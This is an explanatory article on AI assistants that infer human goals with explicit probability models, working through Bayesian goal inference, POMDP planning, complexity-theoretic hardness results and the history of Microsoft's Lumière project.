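# AI assistants built on explicit probabilistic models of human goals, and the computation that held them back

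## What a rational assistant computes

A rational assistant, or model-based assistant, is a program that decides how to help a person by assigning explicit probabilities to the goals the person might have. Its designers write a model of the person that lists the possible goals and describes how someone with each goal would probably behave. As the person acts or speaks, the program updates the probability of each goal and takes the action with the best result on average. Researchers have built such assistants since the 1990s, for office software, robots and, more recently, the video game Minecraft. The calculation can be written on one page, but carrying it out exactly for a person with a realistic range of goals usually takes far longer than the person is willing to wait.

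In *Scaling a Rational Approach to Cooperative Intelligence*, a 2025 grant proposal at the National University of Singapore, the computer scientist Tan Zhi-Xuan uses the term "rational AI" for autonomous systems based on explicit probabilistic modelling and decision-making under uncertainty, "including models of humans and their goals". Zhi-Xuan traces the idea to Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* and gives three reasons why few people have used it. Exact computation was intractable, meaning that no known method keeps its running time manageable as the problem grows. The systems were often too slow to respond to a person in real time in complex environments, and programmers had no convenient software for building them.

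Zhi-Xuan also built several of the remedies. One is Sequential Inverse Plan Search, an algorithm that infers goals 100 to 1,000 times faster than the methods Zhi-Xuan compares it with. Others include its successor, which also handles instructions in ordinary language, a planning library called PDDL.jl, and extensions to Gen, a system for programming probability models. The proposal's account of how things stood "before my research" calls for some caution, because a grant proposal has to persuade a funder that its author has made progress and can make more. Zhi-Xuan cites one paper, from 2018, for the intractability and none for the slowness or the missing software.

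The claim about intractability has independent support. In *AssistanceZero*, a University of California, Berkeley study, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) write that researchers had largely dismissed assistants of this kind for complex settings, in part because making decisions under uncertainty about a person's goals seemed computationally intractable. They add an obstacle that is not on Zhi-Xuan's list. The assistant needs an accurate model of how people act, and with a poor one it may serve real people badly, however fast it runs.

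### Goals and a model of the person

Suppose a person enters a kitchen wanting either tea or coffee, and an assistant can help by fetching ingredients. The assistant starts with a list of possible goals and a prior probability for each, which is the probability it assigns before seeing any evidence. Nothing here favours either drink, so each gets 0.5.

The assistant next needs a human model, which gives the assumed probability of each human action, given the situation and the goal. Designers usually derive these probabilities rather than writing them down one by one. They assume that the person plans, work out how good each action would be for someone with a given goal, and turn those values into probabilities.

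The standard tool for working out the values is the Markov decision process, or MDP, a model of step-by-step choice in which the decision-maker sees the full state of the world. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define an MDP by four things: a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T(s, a, s′) that gives the probability of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward R(s, a). The value of an action is its immediate reward plus whatever the best later choices will earn:

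Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × [sum over s′ of T(s, a, s′) × max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)]

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The equation defines values in terms of other values. Value iteration solves it by starting every value at zero and updating them all repeatedly until they stop changing.

Each goal gives the person in the kitchen a different MDP, because the goal determines the reward. Suppose each step of work has a reward of −1 and there is no discounting. Someone who wants tea finishes in three steps if they start with the kettle and five if they start with the coffee grinder, so the values are −3 and −5. Coffee needs both objects and takes four steps whichever comes first, so starting with either has a value of −4.

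People do not always take the best action, and a human model that assumed they did would break down at the first slip. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the usual remedy in machine learning, Boltzmann rationality, which borrows its name from a distribution in statistical mechanics. It makes the probability of an action proportional to the exponential of its value:

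P(a | s, g) = exp(β × Q(s, a, g)) / [sum over a′ of exp(β × Q(s, a′, g))]

Here g is the goal and β is a noise parameter, which many papers call the rationality parameter. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and when β is large the person almost always picks the best action. In *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), a robot used this rule to guess which task a person was walking towards. With β = 1, the person who wants tea fetches the kettle with probability exp(−3) / (exp(−3) + exp(−5)), or 0.881. The person who wants coffee fetches it with probability 0.5.

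*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) offers a justification for the exponential. If a person settles for good enough, so that their actions fall short of the best one by some fixed amount on average, many patterns of choice could describe them. Of these, the Boltzmann pattern adds no further assumption, in the technical sense that it has the greatest entropy. A larger shortfall corresponds to a smaller β. The tea drinker above falls short by 0.24 steps on average, because there is a 0.119 chance of going for the grinder, which is two steps worse.

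### From the kettle to a belief

When the person fetches the kettle, the assistant uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each goal. It multiplies the goal's prior probability by the probability that a person with that goal would fetch the kettle, then divides by the sum of these products over all goals so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

P(g | a) = P(a | g) × P(g) / [sum over g′ of P(a | g′) × P(g′)]

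For tea this comes to 0.881 × 0.5 / (0.881 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5), or 0.638.

| | Tea | Coffee |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Value of fetching the kettle | −3 | −4 |
| Value of fetching the grinder | −5 | −4 |
| Probability of fetching the kettle | 0.881 | 0.5 |
| Probability of the goal after the kettle | 0.638 | 0.362 |

This is called goal inference. When the model of the human is a planner, as it is here, researchers call it inverse planning, because the assistant runs a model of planning backwards from the action to the goal. Zhi-Xuan's *Research Statement* describes a research programme in these terms, using people's words as well as their actions as evidence of their goals.

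The kettle is weak evidence of tea, since half of all people making coffee also start with it. Even if the person were perfectly rational (β without limit), starting with the kettle would raise the probability of tea to only 0.667. Fetching the grinder would have been stronger evidence, because people making tea seldom touch it. It would have put the probability of coffee at 0.807.

All of these figures are only as accurate as the human model, and the Boltzmann formula has a known defect: it counts near-copies of an option as fully separate options. *LESS is More* (2020) gives the example of a person who can pass an obstacle equally well on the left or the right. The formula gives the left a probability of 0.5. Adding two equally good routes on the right lowers that to 0.25, although nothing about the person has changed. The same defect can affect the kitchen example. If there is a second,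 identical kettle on the shelf, seeing the person take a kettle raises the probability of tea only to 0.584.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' more basic complaint is that human error is systematic as well as noisy. People misjudge small probabilities, react to how a choice is worded, and stop looking once they find something satisfactory. A designer could try to learn these biases from behaviour, but behaviour alone does not show which model of the human is right. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann, who showed that even preferring simpler models does not rule out a person who acts *against* their own preferences. With β set to −1, which describes such a person, the same kettle lowers the probability of tea to 0.193. Nobody would choose that model, but the reason for rejecting it has to come from outside the data.

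### From a belief to an action

The person in the kitchen knows which drink they want, and the assistant doesn't. That makes the assistant's problem a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP: an MDP in which part of the state, here the goal, is hidden. In the definition of Kaelbling and colleagues, a POMDP has everything an MDP has, plus a set of possible observations and a function O(s′, a, o), the probability of observing o when action a leads to state s′. The assistant cannot look up the state, so it keeps a belief b, a probability for every state the world might be in. After each action and observation it computes a new one:

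b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × [sum over s of T(s, a, s′) × b(s)] / P(o | a, b)

In the kitchen example, the goal stays the same from step to step, so the sum has only one term. The observation is the person's next move, so the human model replaces O. The update therefore reduces to Bayes' rule, as in the calculation above. The assistant also doesn't need to store earlier actions and observations, because, as Kaelbling and colleagues explain, a correctly computed belief already includes all the information they provide about the current state.

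The last part of the calculation is the choice. The assistant gives each action a utility under each goal and averages over its belief:

EU(a) = sum over g of b(g) × U(a, g)

Suppose fetching the tea leaves has utility +1 if the person wants tea and −1 if not. Its expected utility is then 0.638 − 0.362 = 0.276. If the assistant asks first, it can bring the right thing for +1, minus 0.2 for the interruption. Asking therefore has utility 0.8 whichever drink the person wants, which is higher than 0.276, so the assistant asks.

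The POMDP framework treats asking a question like any other action. Every action can change the world and provide information, and the framework values both effects on the same scale. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a robot in an office building, which loses time if it stops to ask for directions but also learns something if it drives on and crashes in a dead end. In the kitchen example, the answer raises the expected reward from 0.276 to 1. Decision theorists call this gain of 0.724 the value of information, and it is well above the 0.2 penalty for asking.

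*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Zhi-Xuan's group, describes an assistant for language tasks that makes the same comparison and asks a question only when asking has a higher estimated value than acting. The method also accounts for people correcting mistakes without waiting for a question, which the kitchen example has so far left out. Suppose the person only has to complain about a wrong ingredient, which lowers the value by 0.4, and the assistant then fetches the right one. Acting at once is then worth 1 − 0.362 × 0.4, or 0.855, which is more than asking is worth.

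Without such easy corrections, the assistant should act unasked only when p − (1 − p) exceeds 0.8, where p is the probability of tea, so p must be above 0.9. One observation as informative as the kettle gives 0.638, two give 0.756, three give 0.845 and four give 0.906, so the assistant needs four. Horvitz derived thresholds of this form in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) for LookOut, a Microsoft Research prototype that read incoming email and estimated how likely the user was to want the calendar. LookOut did nothing at low probabilities, asked the user at middle ones and went ahead at high ones. The thresholds rise when a mistaken action would do more harm. In Horvitz's example, an unwanted intrusion is more disruptive to a user deep in other work, so the program should require a higher probability before it acts. If the penalty for the wrong ingredient in the kitchen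 were 5 instead of 1, the assistant would need a probability of 0.967, which takes six observations.

The assistant could also keep watching silently. Three more moves like the kettle would raise the value of acting to 0.812, barely above the value of asking now, and by then the person may have made the tea alone. To weigh this option properly, the assistant has to consider each move the person might make next, the belief it would hold afterwards, and what it would do with that belief. This is called belief-space planning, and it accounts for most of the computation in solving a POMDP.

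Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who advocate the approach, argue that a rational agent need not maximise expected utility, and that expected utility theory does not determine which preferences are acceptable. They would hold an assistant to the standards of a good assistant, which may differ from what its user prefers. The difference hardly matters when the possible goals are making tea and making coffee, but it would if one of the goals were to harm a guest.

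### Where the cost grows

With two goals, all of this can be done on a pocket calculator. But suppose the assistant is helping someone gather items for a meal, and the goal may be any subset of 20 items. Each item is either in or out, so there are 2²⁰ possible goals, a little over a million. The human model uses the value of the observed action under every goal, so the assistant has to solve a planning problem for each one. At a tenth of a second per problem, a single update takes about 105,000 seconds, or 29 hours, which is too long to help with the meal.

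A thousand processors would cut the update for each observed action to 105 seconds, but adding ten items to the list would cancel that gain. A designer could compute some of the values in advance, but only if the kitchen and the list of goals never changed.

Planning ahead requires further computation. An assistant that plans in belief space needs a value for every belief it might come to hold, and beliefs vary continuously. If it rounds every probability to the nearest tenth, two goals allow 11 different beliefs. Ten goals allow 92,378, the number of ways to divide ten tenths among ten goals, and rounding to hundredths raises this to about 4.3 trillion. A person in a kitchen has many more than ten possible goals, and a person at a computer has even more.

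Counting like this proves nothing by itself, since a clever method might skip most of the goals and beliefs, but formal hardness results for POMDPs go back to 1987. What researchers attempted also suggests that the problem is hard. Laidlaw and colleagues report that the few earlier studies of assistance games, in which person and assistant share a reward that only the person knows at the start, had around ten possible goals or fewer. These studies used small grid worlds, with goals such as collecting lemons or gemstones. In September 2026, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues still called exact POMDP planning intractable. When a user can express any intent in ordinary language, nobody can list all the goals. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' assistant works with a handful of guesses about the user's intent, five in one of their two tests, and looks only one exchange ahead, a limit they call myopic.

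### Training on human approval

Most AI assistants in use work differently. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge a language model's responses, and training adjusts the model towards responses that people rate highly. The heavy computation happens once, before anyone uses the product. The developer never writes down a list of goals or a probability for each. In *Building Machines that Learn and Think with People*, Collins, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), including Zhi-Xuan, say they would rather build in an understanding of the user, because one that has to emerge as a by-product of training may be brittle.

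Laidlaw and colleagues object that training that rewards a single well-rated response discourages the assistant from hedging or asking a clarifying question, and so gives it little reason to stay uncertain about what the user wants. Raters can also be fooled, and the training then rewards whatever fooled them. Zhi-Xuan's proposal adds that language models plan unreliably, but the evidence comes from papers published from 2023 to 2025, and the models have changed a good deal since.

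A model without an explicit belief may still have an implicit one. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) looked for beliefs inside language models that recommend flights. Their models learned from example answers, not approval ratings, so the results bear only indirectly on the contrast. In each of five rounds, the model saw three flights, recommended one, then learned which one the user preferred. One copy of the model had been trained on the recommendations of an exact Bayesian assistant, and another on the user's true choices. The first copy's recommendations matched the exact assistant's 84% of the time and the second's 69%, compared with 33% for guessing.

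Tsvilodub and colleagues could also read approximate beliefs about the user from the middle layers of both networks, more accurately in the one that had learned from the Bayesian assistant. When they altered those beliefs, that network's recommendations shifted too, but only partly. A trained network can therefore carry something like the belief that a rational assistant represents explicitly, but researchers need special tools to read it. The better of the two networks also needed an exact Bayesian assistant to learn from. That assistant took little computation to build because the user cared about four features of a flight, each with one of five possible weights, which makes at most 625 possible goals.

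## Why the exact computation is intractable

Complexity theory is the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the time and memory they require. Researchers use it to find out whether a clever method could avoid the huge counts in the meal example, and they have proved a hardness result for nearly every part of the assistant's work.

### From P to undecidable

Complexity theorists study how running time grows with the length of the input, n. They count a problem as tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n². The yes-or-no problems with such a method form the class P. Exponential time, such as 2ⁿ, grows much faster. *Mindshaping the world can make mindreading tractable* (Zeppi and Blokpoel, 2017) compares n² and 2ⁿ for a machine that takes a hundredth of a millisecond per step. An input of size 20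 takes 4 milliseconds at n² and 10.5 seconds at 2ⁿ. At size 50, the times are 25 milliseconds and about 357 years. With the exponential method, a computer a thousand times faster could handle inputs only ten units longer in the same time.

The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. The standard example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether the variables in a formula such as "(x or not y) and (y or z)" can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. A computer can check one setting quickly, but 100 variables have 2¹⁰⁰ possible settings. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. Researchers usually prove that a problem is NP-hard with a reduction, a fast procedure that rewrites any satisfiability formula as a case of that problem.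 Most computer scientists believe that NP-hard problems have no polynomial-time method, but nobody has proved it.

PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP. A problem is PSPACE-complete if it belongs to PSPACE and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. A solution to a satisfiability problem is one list of choices, but a solution to a PSPACE-complete problem is often more like a winning strategy in a board game, with a reply to every possible move, and can be too long to write down. Undecidable problems are harder still, because no program can answer one correctly for every input, even with unlimited time and memory.

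### Updating the belief

A Bayesian network represents a probability model compactly, as a set of variables and, for each one, a table of its probabilities given the variables it directly depends on. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that computing exact probabilities in such networks is NP-hard. A network can encode a satisfiability formula by representing each of the formula's variables as a coin toss and each clause (each bracketed part) as a node that is true when the clause holds, with a final node that is true when all the clauses hold. The probability that the final node is true is above zero exactly when some setting of the variables satisfies the formula, so a fast way to compute that probability would also solve satisfiability quickly.

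Cooper's theorem is about belief networks in general, but *A combination of exact algorithms for inference on Bayesian belief networks* points out that exact inference takes much less than exponential time on some classes of network. The tea-or-coffee model is easy because it has a single goal variable and Bayes' rule needs only one multiplication per goal.

An approximate answer would be good enough for most assistants, but Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximation is NP-hard too. Their result applies to estimating the probability of one thing given that another has been observed, with any fixed margin of error below ½. Even an estimate that rough can distinguish a probability of 0 from a probability of 1. In sampling, the difficulty comes from the evidence. Without evidence, a program can run the network forwards a few thousand times and count the outcomes. With evidence,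 the simplest version of this method has to discard every run that disagrees with what the program observed. If the observed actions had a probability of one in a million, it keeps about one run in a million. An assistant that infers goals from actions always has evidence, and it gathers more with every step.

### Planning when a state is a combination of facts

The human model needs the value of each action under each goal, and computing those values means solving an MDP. This can be done in polynomial time, but according to *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987), the problem is among the hardest in P, so splitting it over a great many processors most likely won't help much. An assistant can still give each processor a different goal, as in the meal example, but extra processors will probably help less with any single goal.

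"Polynomial" here means polynomial in the number of states. Suppose each of 50 objects in a kitchen is either in the cupboard or on the counter. The designer can describe this with 50 variables and a few dozen rules for when an action is possible and what it changes, but there are 2⁵⁰ states, about a quadrillion. Value iteration updates every state repeatedly, so its running time is polynomial in the number of states and therefore exponential in the size of the designer's description.

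In 1994 Tom Bylander showed that planning directly from the compact description, instead of unpacking it, cannot always make the problem tractable unless P equals PSPACE. Even in the simplest version, where each action has only one possible outcome and the planner sees everything, deciding whether any sequence of actions reaches the goal is PSPACE-complete. One reason is that the shortest plan can be exponentially long. The Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 discs takes a few lines to describe and 1,048,575 moves to solve. Planning is harder still when outcomes depend on chance. Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues (2000), in *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems*, report that for MDPs in certain very compact forms, no polynomial-time method can compute the best policy (the rule that says what to do in each situation). That result does not depend on any unproved assumption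 about complexity classes.

Few household tasks resemble the Tower of Hanoi, however, and planning programs often solve large everyday problems quickly.

### Why hidden information makes planning hard

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also proved the central result about POMDPs. It is PSPACE-complete to decide whether some policy earns at least a target reward, on average, within a given number of steps. The input lists every state in a table, so the difficulty this time comes from what the planner cannot see.

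The proof is a reduction from quantified Boolean formulas, in which each variable is introduced by "for every" or "there is". For example, the clauses "x or y" and "not x or not y" are both true exactly when x and y differ. The statement "for every y there is an x that makes both clauses true" is true, since x can be the opposite of y. The statement "there is an x that makes both clauses true for every y" is false, because x must be chosen before y is known. Deciding whether such a formula is true, when it can have any number of variables and alternate between "for every" and "there is", is the standard PSPACE-complete problem.

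The reduction turns the formula into a game of chance:

1. Nature picks one of the clauses at random and keeps it hidden.
2. The game goes through the variables in order. At each "for every" variable, nature tosses a coin and the agent sees the result. At each "there is" variable, the agent chooses true or false.
3. At the end, the agent loses one point if the hidden clause is false.

Because any clause might be the hidden one, the agent can be certain of losing nothing only if its strategy makes every clause true after every sequence of coin tosses. Such a strategy exists exactly when the formula is true. In the false statement above, the agent has to pick x first. If it picks "true", it loses when the hidden clause is "not x or not y" and the coin makes y true. Each of these events has probability ½, so the expected reward is −¼, and picking "false" does no better. A method that could determine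 whether the best expected reward is 0 or lower could therefore determine the truth of any quantified formula.

If the agent could see which clause nature picked, it would set x to true for the first clause and to false for the second, and would never lose, even though the formula is false. A state records the clause, how far the game has got, the latest value, and whether the clause is already true, so a formula with 200 clauses and 50 variables needs about 40,000 states whether or not the agent can see the clause. With everything visible, value iteration would solve that quickly. With the clause hidden, the right choice can depend on every earlier toss. If nature controls 25 of the variables, there are 2²⁵ possible sequences of tosses, or about 34 million. Adding two variables, one for each side, doubles that number but adds only 1,600 states.

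Like a person's goal, the hidden clause stays fixed from the start and determines what counts as success. But the agent in the game learns nothing about the clause along the way, whereas an assistant learns about the goal from what the person does. This learning does not remove the difficulty. Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli proved in 2010 that helping a person with a hidden goal over a limited number of steps is also PSPACE-complete.

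### No deadline, or two planners

Without a limit on the number of steps, the question becomes undecidable. Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003), in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, proved that no program can determine, for every POMDP, whether some policy reaches a given total reward over an unlimited number of steps. This holds with or without discounting. Without discounting, even approximate versions are undecidable.

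This matters less for assistants than it may seem. Most tasks they help with have a deadline, as cooking dinner does. Where later rewards count for less, a planner can ignore the distant future with a known limit on how much reward it loses. With a discount factor of 0.95 and rewards of at most 1 per step, everything after step 149 is worth less than 0.01 in total. A 149-step problem is still PSPACE-complete in general, but a program can solve it in principle.

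All of this treats the person as part of the environment, with behaviour that the human model predicts. The problem is harder when the person and the assistant are both planning and each sees something the other cannot. For example, the person may know which guests are coming, while the assistant knows what is in the freezer. In 2002 Daniel Bernstein and colleagues proved that finding the best pair of plans is complete for NEXP, the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time, even when there are fewer steps than states. NEXP is known to contain problems outside P, so this problem is certain to be intractable. Neither planner can work from a single belief about the world, because the best action also depends on what the other may have seen and will do about it. Using a fixed human model reduces the problem to a POMDP, but the assistant then does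 not account for the person adapting to it.

### When goal inference is easy

These theorems describe the worst case. An NP-hard problem may have only a few hard instances, and those may not resemble the situations an assistant would face in a kitchen. Blokpoel's (2010) master's thesis, *How Action Understanding can be Rational, Bayesian and Tractable*, starts from the observation that people guess each other's goals in a fraction of a second. If they do this by something like Bayesian inference, everyday situations must have some property that makes the inference easy, and the thesis tries to find it.

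In the supplementary material for their 2010 paper, Blokpoel, Kwisthout and colleagues examined an inverse-planning model that Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum had published the year before. Baker and colleagues had used three versions of the model to predict how people judge where a figure in a maze is heading. The figure has one fixed goal in the simplest version, a goal that can change at each step in another, and subgoals within a larger goal in the third. Blokpoel and colleagues proved that all three are tractable because their treewidth, a measure of how many variables a method has to consider together, is at most 6 however long the figure walks.

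Inferring a person's goals becomes NP-hard when the person may have many at once. Blokpoel's thesis gives a small example with two goals. A boy whose stomach is rumbling passes over a sour apple and eats a candy bar, and his mother concludes that he was hungry and wanted something sweet. The hardness proof turns each variable of a satisfiability formula into a goal that the person either has or lacks, and each clause into an action. An observer who sees all the actions knows that every clause is true, so finding the most probable combination of goals amounts to finding values for the variables that satisfy the formula. Seeing fewer actions doesn't make the problem easier, since a single action can encode the whole formula, and seeing more doesn't help by itself.

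Blokpoel and colleagues then used parameterised complexity, which asks what exactly causes the exponential growth. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable for a quantity k if some method runs in time f(k) × nᶜ, where c is a constant. The function f may grow explosively, but if k stays small the method can cope with a large n. They showed that goal inference is fixed-parameter tractable for the number of simultaneous goals, on the assumption that each goal variable has a limited number of possible values. Blokpoel, Wareham and colleagues (2013), in *A computational-level explanation of the speed of goal inference*, dropped that assumption. As Zeppi and Blokpoel report their results, inference is tractable if there are few goal variables *and* each has few possible values, and limiting only one of the two is not enough, even if the person also has few actions to choose from and the observer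 sees only a few of them. The meal example shows why both matter:

| What the person might want | Goal variables | Values of each | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea or coffee | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Three courses, five dishes for each | 3 | 5 | 125 |
| Any subset of 20 items | 20 | 2 | 1,048,576 |
| One of a million complete menus | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

Inference is also easy if each goal variable has few values and the most probable combination has a probability close to 1. This condition is hard to meet because it applies to the whole combination. If the assistant is 90% sure about each of 20 items independently, its best guess at the full list has a probability of only 0.12. At 99% per item, the probability is 0.82. So the condition tends to hold when the person has already made their wishes fairly plain, but an assistant is most useful before then.

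Both routes require a short list of possible values for each goal, and Zeppi and Blokpoel could not explain what keeps that list short for people. They considered shared customs, which can limit how many things people try to do at once and make behaviour easier to interpret, but no known mechanism of this kind limits the range of possible intentions. The designer of an assistant can impose a limit, as the builders of the small grid worlds did. The assistant then runs quickly but cannot recognise a goal that the designer left out. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' assistant guesses its short list as it runs, so its accuracy depends on whatever produces the guesses.

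These results also leave out much of the computation, because the proofs take the probability of each action under each goal as given, while an inverse planner has to compute it by planning. An assistant could meet every condition for easy inference and still have to solve one of Bylander's planning problems for each goal it considers.

Blokpoel doesn't think approximation, the usual answer to intractability, settles the matter, because approximating the most probable explanation in a Bayesian network is itself intractable in general. If a mind or a program does run an approximate method, that method is the one to analyse, including the conditions under which it works. In *Intentional communication*, van Rooij and colleagues (2011) recommend the same kind of analysis for how people understand each other's signals, to find which conditions make the computation easy and which make it hard.

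### One of several fixed worlds

A person's goal usually stays the same while an assistant is helping, but this may not make planning any easier than in a POMDP where anything hidden can change. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) studies a closely related case. The agent is in one of several possible environments, which share the same states, actions and observations but may differ in how actions work or what earns a reward. It doesn't know which environment it is in, and it stays in the same one throughout. The paper proves that planning for a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete in this case, as it is for ordinary POMDPs.

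A hidden goal mostly fits this description. Each goal gives one environment, with its own reward and, because people with different goals act differently, its own pattern of human behaviour. But a multi-environment POMDP has no prior probabilities, and a policy's value is its result in the worst environment. Suppose the assistant in the kitchen cannot ask and must fetch either tea leaves or coffee beans, for +1 if right and −1 if wrong. A worst-case planner would toss a coin, which guarantees an average of 0 whichever drink the person wants. A rational assistant that has seen the person take the kettle fetches the tea leaves, for the expected 0.276 calculated earlier. Brice and colleagues show that with n environments the planner never needs to randomise over more than n fixed policies, so randomising adds little to the difficulty.

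*On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2026) defines a version that fits the assistant better, though mainly as a tool for its proofs. In a "hidden mixture", a random draw with known probabilities picks the environment at the start. An assistant with a prior over goals faces this situation. A hidden mixture is an ordinary POMDP, so by the 1987 result it is no harder than PSPACE.

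Bovy and colleagues prove that the multi-environment problem becomes easier, though still NP-complete, if actions and observations involve no chance or if the agent observes nothing. The first condition would cover an assistant whose user always acts the same way given the goal and the situation, in a world without chance events. It would not cover a Boltzmann-rational user, who makes random mistakes. However, an MDP that is easy on its own can become PSPACE-complete when the agent faces several versions of it, even if they differ only in the state labels the agent sees.

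Bovy and colleagues also consider POMDPs in which every state has some chance of revealing itself. These are still PSPACE-hard, even though an assistant that learns a fixed goal once can stop guessing. The proof takes the game with the hidden clause and lets the agent see the true state half the time. The agent might still never see it, and an exactly optimal plan has to handle that case perfectly. Over 50 steps, the chance of this is 1 in 2⁵⁰, or about one in a quadrillion. An agent that ignored the possibility would lose almost nothing, so in this example the hardness applies only to an assistant that needs the exact answer.

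## The Lumière project and the Microsoft Office Assistant, 1993 to 1997

In 1993 a group at Microsoft Research began Lumière, a project to build an assistant for users of the Excel spreadsheet program. Microsoft released parts of it in January 1997 in the Office Assistant, which appeared as an animated paperclip. The group knew how hard exact inference could be. One member, Eric Horvitz, had written papers with Gregory Cooper and with Paul Dagum, who both helped establish the hardness results for Bayesian networks.

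The group avoided one of the largest computations in goal inference by not using a planner. They asked experts to estimate the probability of each action directly, instead of deriving it from the action's value as the kitchen assistant does. But this required experts who knew what Excel users do when they are stuck.

### Guessing goals from the next room

*The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) describes how the researchers first tested whether people could do the assistant's job. Volunteers with different levels of skill worked through a set of Excel tasks. Human experts, who did not know what the tasks were, watched a copy of each volunteer's screen from a separate room and typed advice that appeared on a second monitor. The researchers had told the volunteers that the advice would come from an experimental help system that followed their actions and occasionally guessed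 how to help.

The experts sometimes identified a user's goal suddenly after a period of confusion, but they were typically unsure what the user was trying to do and whether a given piece of help would be useful. Bad advice distracted users from their work. They read it carefully, even though they knew the system was experimental, and often began trying the features it mentioned. The experts took this as a sign that they had guessed right and gave more advice of the same kind. With practice, they offered advice less readily, broke it into small steps and phrased it conditionally ("if you are trying to do this, then...").

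These experts had a human understanding of spreadsheets and of other people, but they were still unsure. A faster computer with the same view of the screen would have had no more evidence than they did. Horvitz and colleagues don't report how often the experts guessed wrong.

The sessions also showed the group signs that a user may need help: opening one menu after another, stopping suddenly after a period of activity, selecting an object and lingering over it, undoing what they have just done, or taking more steps than necessary. The document's content can also be a clue, but the first versions made little use of it.

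### Goals, needs and competence

The group drew the problem as an influence diagram, which is a Bayesian network with extra nodes for the actions the assistant can take and for how much the user would value the result. The diagram separates goals from needs. A goal is the task the user is working on, such as making a chart. A need is the information or automatic action that would make the task quicker or easier.

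Two users with the same goal can have different needs, because needs also depend on competence, which depends on the user's background and the help they have already read. Needs affect what the user does with the mouse and keyboard, and which words they type if they ask a question. The user's utility depends on their needs, the help the assistant gives and how much that help distracts them.

In one small part of the model, users who would welcome help are more likely to pause and to have just searched through several menus. But people also pause when something unrelated, such as a phone call, distracts them. A pause after a menu search is therefore better evidence that a user would welcome help than a pause alone, because a distraction would explain the pause but not the search.

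In *Intelligent user assistance facility*, a patent that Microsoft applied for in 1996, Horvitz, Breese and colleagues give an example of how the user's competence changed the program's suggestions. After the same sequence of actions, the top suggestions were about fonts and advanced formatting for an expert, and about rows and columns, alignment and basic chart formatting for a novice. When the user then typed "How do I make this look prettier?", automatic formatting moved to the top of the list.

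The Excel prototype covered about 40 problems and recognised about 600 terms in typed questions. Heckerman and Horvitz (1998), in *Inferring Informational Goals from Free-Text Queries*, explain the method for questions. It assumes that the user has one problem at a time, ignores the order of the words, and treats each word as independent of the others once the problem is known. The probability of a problem g is then proportional to a simple product:

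P(g) × [product of P(w | g) over the known words in the question] × [product of 1 − P(w | g) over the known words not in it]

For 40 problems and 600 terms, this takes 24,000 multiplications, a small job even for a computer of the time. The assumptions discard much of the meaning, as Heckerman and Horvitz acknowledge, and the group later restored some of it. For example, "this chart" suggests that the user already has a chart, while "a chart" suggests that they want to make one, so experts could give the two phrases different probabilities. The prototype multiplied the resulting probabilities, with a weighting, by those it had inferred from the user's actions.

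### How long an action counts as evidence

Unlike the tea drinker, a person using a spreadsheet moves from one goal to another. A full model of this gives the user a goal at every moment and makes each goal depend on the one before. The POMDP belief update allows for this, but its sum, which had one term for the tea drinker, now has more than one. With 40 goals, each update takes only 1,600 multiplications, although experts would have to supply 1,600 probabilities of moving from one goal to another. The amount of computation grows, as it did with the items in the meal example, when other hidden variables also carry over from one moment to the next, such as whether the user is distracted or finds the task hard. In the patent, Horvitz and colleagues write that networks with copies of the variables for different times can be difficult to compute and lead to "unacceptable response times". This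 statement from the project's engineers directly supports Zhi-Xuan's claim that such systems were too slow.

The earliest Excel models inferred only the user's current goal and built time into the definition of each observation. One observation might be "the user opened the chart menu less than 10 seconds ago". The program could then treat each update as a separate problem, independent of earlier ones. The drawback is that an action counts fully after 9 seconds but not at all after 11.

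The group also tried giving older evidence less weight. For each kind of action, experts chose a horizon, during which the action kept its full weight, and a rate of decay after that. They found it useful to express the decay as a half-life, measured in the number of actions the user had taken since.

The following figures are illustrative. Suppose the probability that a user needs help with charts is 0.2, and that closing a chart dialog box without using it is six times as likely if they do need help as if they don't. Let the horizon be two actions and the half-life five. In Lumière, the probabilities decay to the values they would have if the user had never done the action. If that would be no evidence either way, the ratio falls from 6 towards 1, and after n actions (for n of 2 or more) it is:

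1 + 5 × ½^((n − 2)/5)

| Actions since closing the dialog box | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the user needs help with charts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 6 | 0.60 |
| 7 | 3.5 | 0.47 |
| 12 | 2.25 | 0.36 |
| 17 | 1.63 | 0.29 |

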